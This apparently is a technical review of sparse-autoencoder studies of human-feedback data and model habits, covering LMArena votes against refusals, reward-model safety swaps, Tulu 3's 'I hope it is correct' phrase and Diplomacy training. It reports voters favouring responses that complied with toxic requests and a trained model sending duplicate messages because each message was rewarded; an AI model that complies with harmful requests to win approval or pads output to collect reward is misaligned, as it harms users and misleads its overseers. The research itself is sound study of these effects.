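LMArena users' strongest preference was against refusals. Refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and avoiding sexual descriptions lowered it by 14. The researchers read pairs with large activations for the refusal feature and found that one response typically refused a toxic request correctly while the other often complied, and that people overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

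The name "refuses user's request" seems to cover only part of what the feature detects. The feature appears in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. If both figures are right, at least 45% of the pairs with the feature contain no explicit refusal. The regression uses activations, so the 31 points reflect everything the feature responds to, perhaps including evasive answers. The name is more reliable for the large activations that the researchers read.

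This preference was also partly known already. Earlier work had found that training on LMArena data makes models less safe, and a 2025 method that prompts language models and clusters the results had found that many of the choices conflict with safety. WIMHF added an estimate of the preference's size and a way to find the pairs responsible.

The paper also compares WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices, then clusters and tests them. Each method produced 50 preferences, ten for each of five datasets. Of these, 43 were significant for WIMHF and 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When one regression included both lists, 34 of WIMHF's preferences and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant, so each method found something the other missed. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the unsafe preferences and the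 preference for formatting on LMArena, and its principles were more general, such as answering with creativity and clarity.

One specific preference it missed, which few analysts would have put on a list, was against mentioning environmental sustainability. Such mentions lowered the win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment. The feature's name is accurate but doesn't explain the preference. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

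### Changing the data to test a discovery

WIMHF tested whether some preferences held in other datasets by having GPT-5-mini annotate 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the named property. This tests the name as well as the feature. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A preference found in one group of annotators may therefore not hold for another, and a developer who mixes the datasets may train a model on conflicting signals.

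They also tested whether the refusal feature identifies data that make models unsafe. They took the LMArena pairs with the largest activations, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the modified data. Without swaps, the reward model picked the right response on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. With 1,000 swaps, it was right on 46.2%. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics, stayed about the same.

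This experiment confirms that the selected pairs affect safety, but not that finding them required an SAE. A language model told to look for refusals of harmful requests could probably have found many of them too. The SAE's advantage is that it found them without anyone deciding in advance to look for refusals.

The same swaps changed LMArena's rankings, moving 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on its rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. The new ratings depend on the decision not to count votes against refusals. That decision is a judgement about what the rankings should measure, and the data can't settle it.

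Finally, the researchers adjusted the predictions to individual annotators. In Community Alignment, people disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or lists. Most preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers fitted general weights to people who had rated few conversations. For each of the others, they adjusted only the weight for paragraphs, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The AUC on the person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%. The gain is small and the preference is familiar, but the method lets a developer personalise formatting without also personalising political views.

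### Habits of language models

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for unanticipated model behaviour by comparing how often each feature of its SAE is active in different models' responses to the same prompts. A language model then renames the features with the largest differences and summarises them as hypotheses, and a second language model checks every response for the named properties.

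On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle mentioned a carton and then asked about a basket, it pointed out that no basket had appeared. An experienced user might have noticed these habits, but it is harder to imagine anyone predicting that LLaVA-Next, a model trained further to handle images, would sometimes add stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" to its answers. It did so 8.6 points more often than the model it came from.

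Two baselines that used only language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average. They tended to describe general qualities, such as flawed reasoning, while the SAE identified specific behaviors, such as asking a clarifying question. However, the checks used the same responses in which the SAE had found the differences, so they confirm that the habits were present in those responses but not that the habits would appear with other prompts.

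The researchers tested one finding on new prompts. They had compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that features for role-play in the prompt and for treating objects as people in the response occurred together more often in later models. They then generated 185 new role-play prompts. Later models again treated objects as people more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

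To find pairs of features that occur together, the method uses normalised pointwise mutual information:

```
NPMI = ln(p_ij / (p_i × p_j)) / (−ln p_ij)
```

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of texts with each feature, and p_ij is the share with both. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts and both occur in 0.8%, the result is about 0.91. The method looks for pairs with a high value whose names have little in common, since related concepts such as "dog" and "pet" are expected to occur together.

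The researchers tested this by hiding ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method found the correlations, but a language model given all the texts found them unreliably, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

They then searched 10,000 examples from the training data for Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline hadn't found this pattern. To see whether Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, the researchers wrote new prompts that varied five properties. Tulu 3 used it in response to problems with several parts and a named character, including some programming questions. A comparable Llama model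 never used it.

This is one of the best-confirmed discoveries in the literature, because the test used new prompts and deliberately changed the properties. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers gave to the model that wrote the examples, and they published it in their paper. A reader of the paper could have anticipated the phrase in the data, but not that a named character in a programming question would help trigger it.

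### Behaviour that changes during training

Yan and colleagues tested whether hypotheses helped other language models tell early Diplomacy excerpts from late ones. The success rates come from small samples:

| Source of the hypotheses | Significant | Tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the games | 3 | 14 | 21% |
| Single SAE features | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Grouped SAE features | 26 | 29 | 90% |

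The difference between summaries and single features could easily be due to chance, but the difference between single and grouped features is too large for that. However, the grouped features had also been filtered beforehand for how interesting they were. Filtering single features the same way raised their rate, but not to the groups' rate. The examples Yan and colleagues print for summaries and single features all have p-values above 0.05, so readers can't see which three from summaries and which nine from single features passed.

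The main test also made the judge's task easier by always choosing a late excerpt that contained the concept in the hypothesis and pairing it with a random early excerpt. If 5% of excerpts refer to Napoleon both early and late in training, the hypothesis "references to Napoleon increase" will help the judge nearly every time, although nothing has changed. When both excerpts were random, SAE hypotheses still raised average accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the main test, so the selection doesn't explain the whole result. Keyword counts also confirmed that talk of emperors and royal titles increased in this training run.

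People found the hypotheses harder to use. In a study with 32 participants, 7 of 12 SAE hypotheses improved their guesses, as did 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another about foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because some excerpts contained no foreign language. The study had only 277 answers across 18 hypotheses, so most individual results are very uncertain.

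Yan and colleagues also tested hypotheses in the game itself by putting ten of the grouped ones into the instructions of a model that hadn't trained on Diplomacy. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, or 14%. They describe ten games with the hypotheses and ten without, and report a t-statistic of 2.91, which would be clearly significant. But with ten games each, the published averages and standard deviations give only about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reported value would fit 20 games each. Even if the improvement is real, they tested all ten hypotheses together and didn't compare them with ten from the summaries.

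SAE features distinguished a successful training run from a failed one starting at the sixth training step, while the runs' scores remained similar until the ninth. Most of the signal came from one feature, which tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. Counting uses of that command would have worked as well, but only for someone who already knew that it mattered.

The clearest surprise came from following up an SAE feature by hand. The feature showed that the model had started sending duplicate messages, which was predictable because training gave a small reward for every message. While looking into it, the researchers noticed that the model was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Exact text searches confirmed both habits. Such searches are easy to run, but nobody had a reason to check the diary for repetition before investigating the duplicate-message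 feature.
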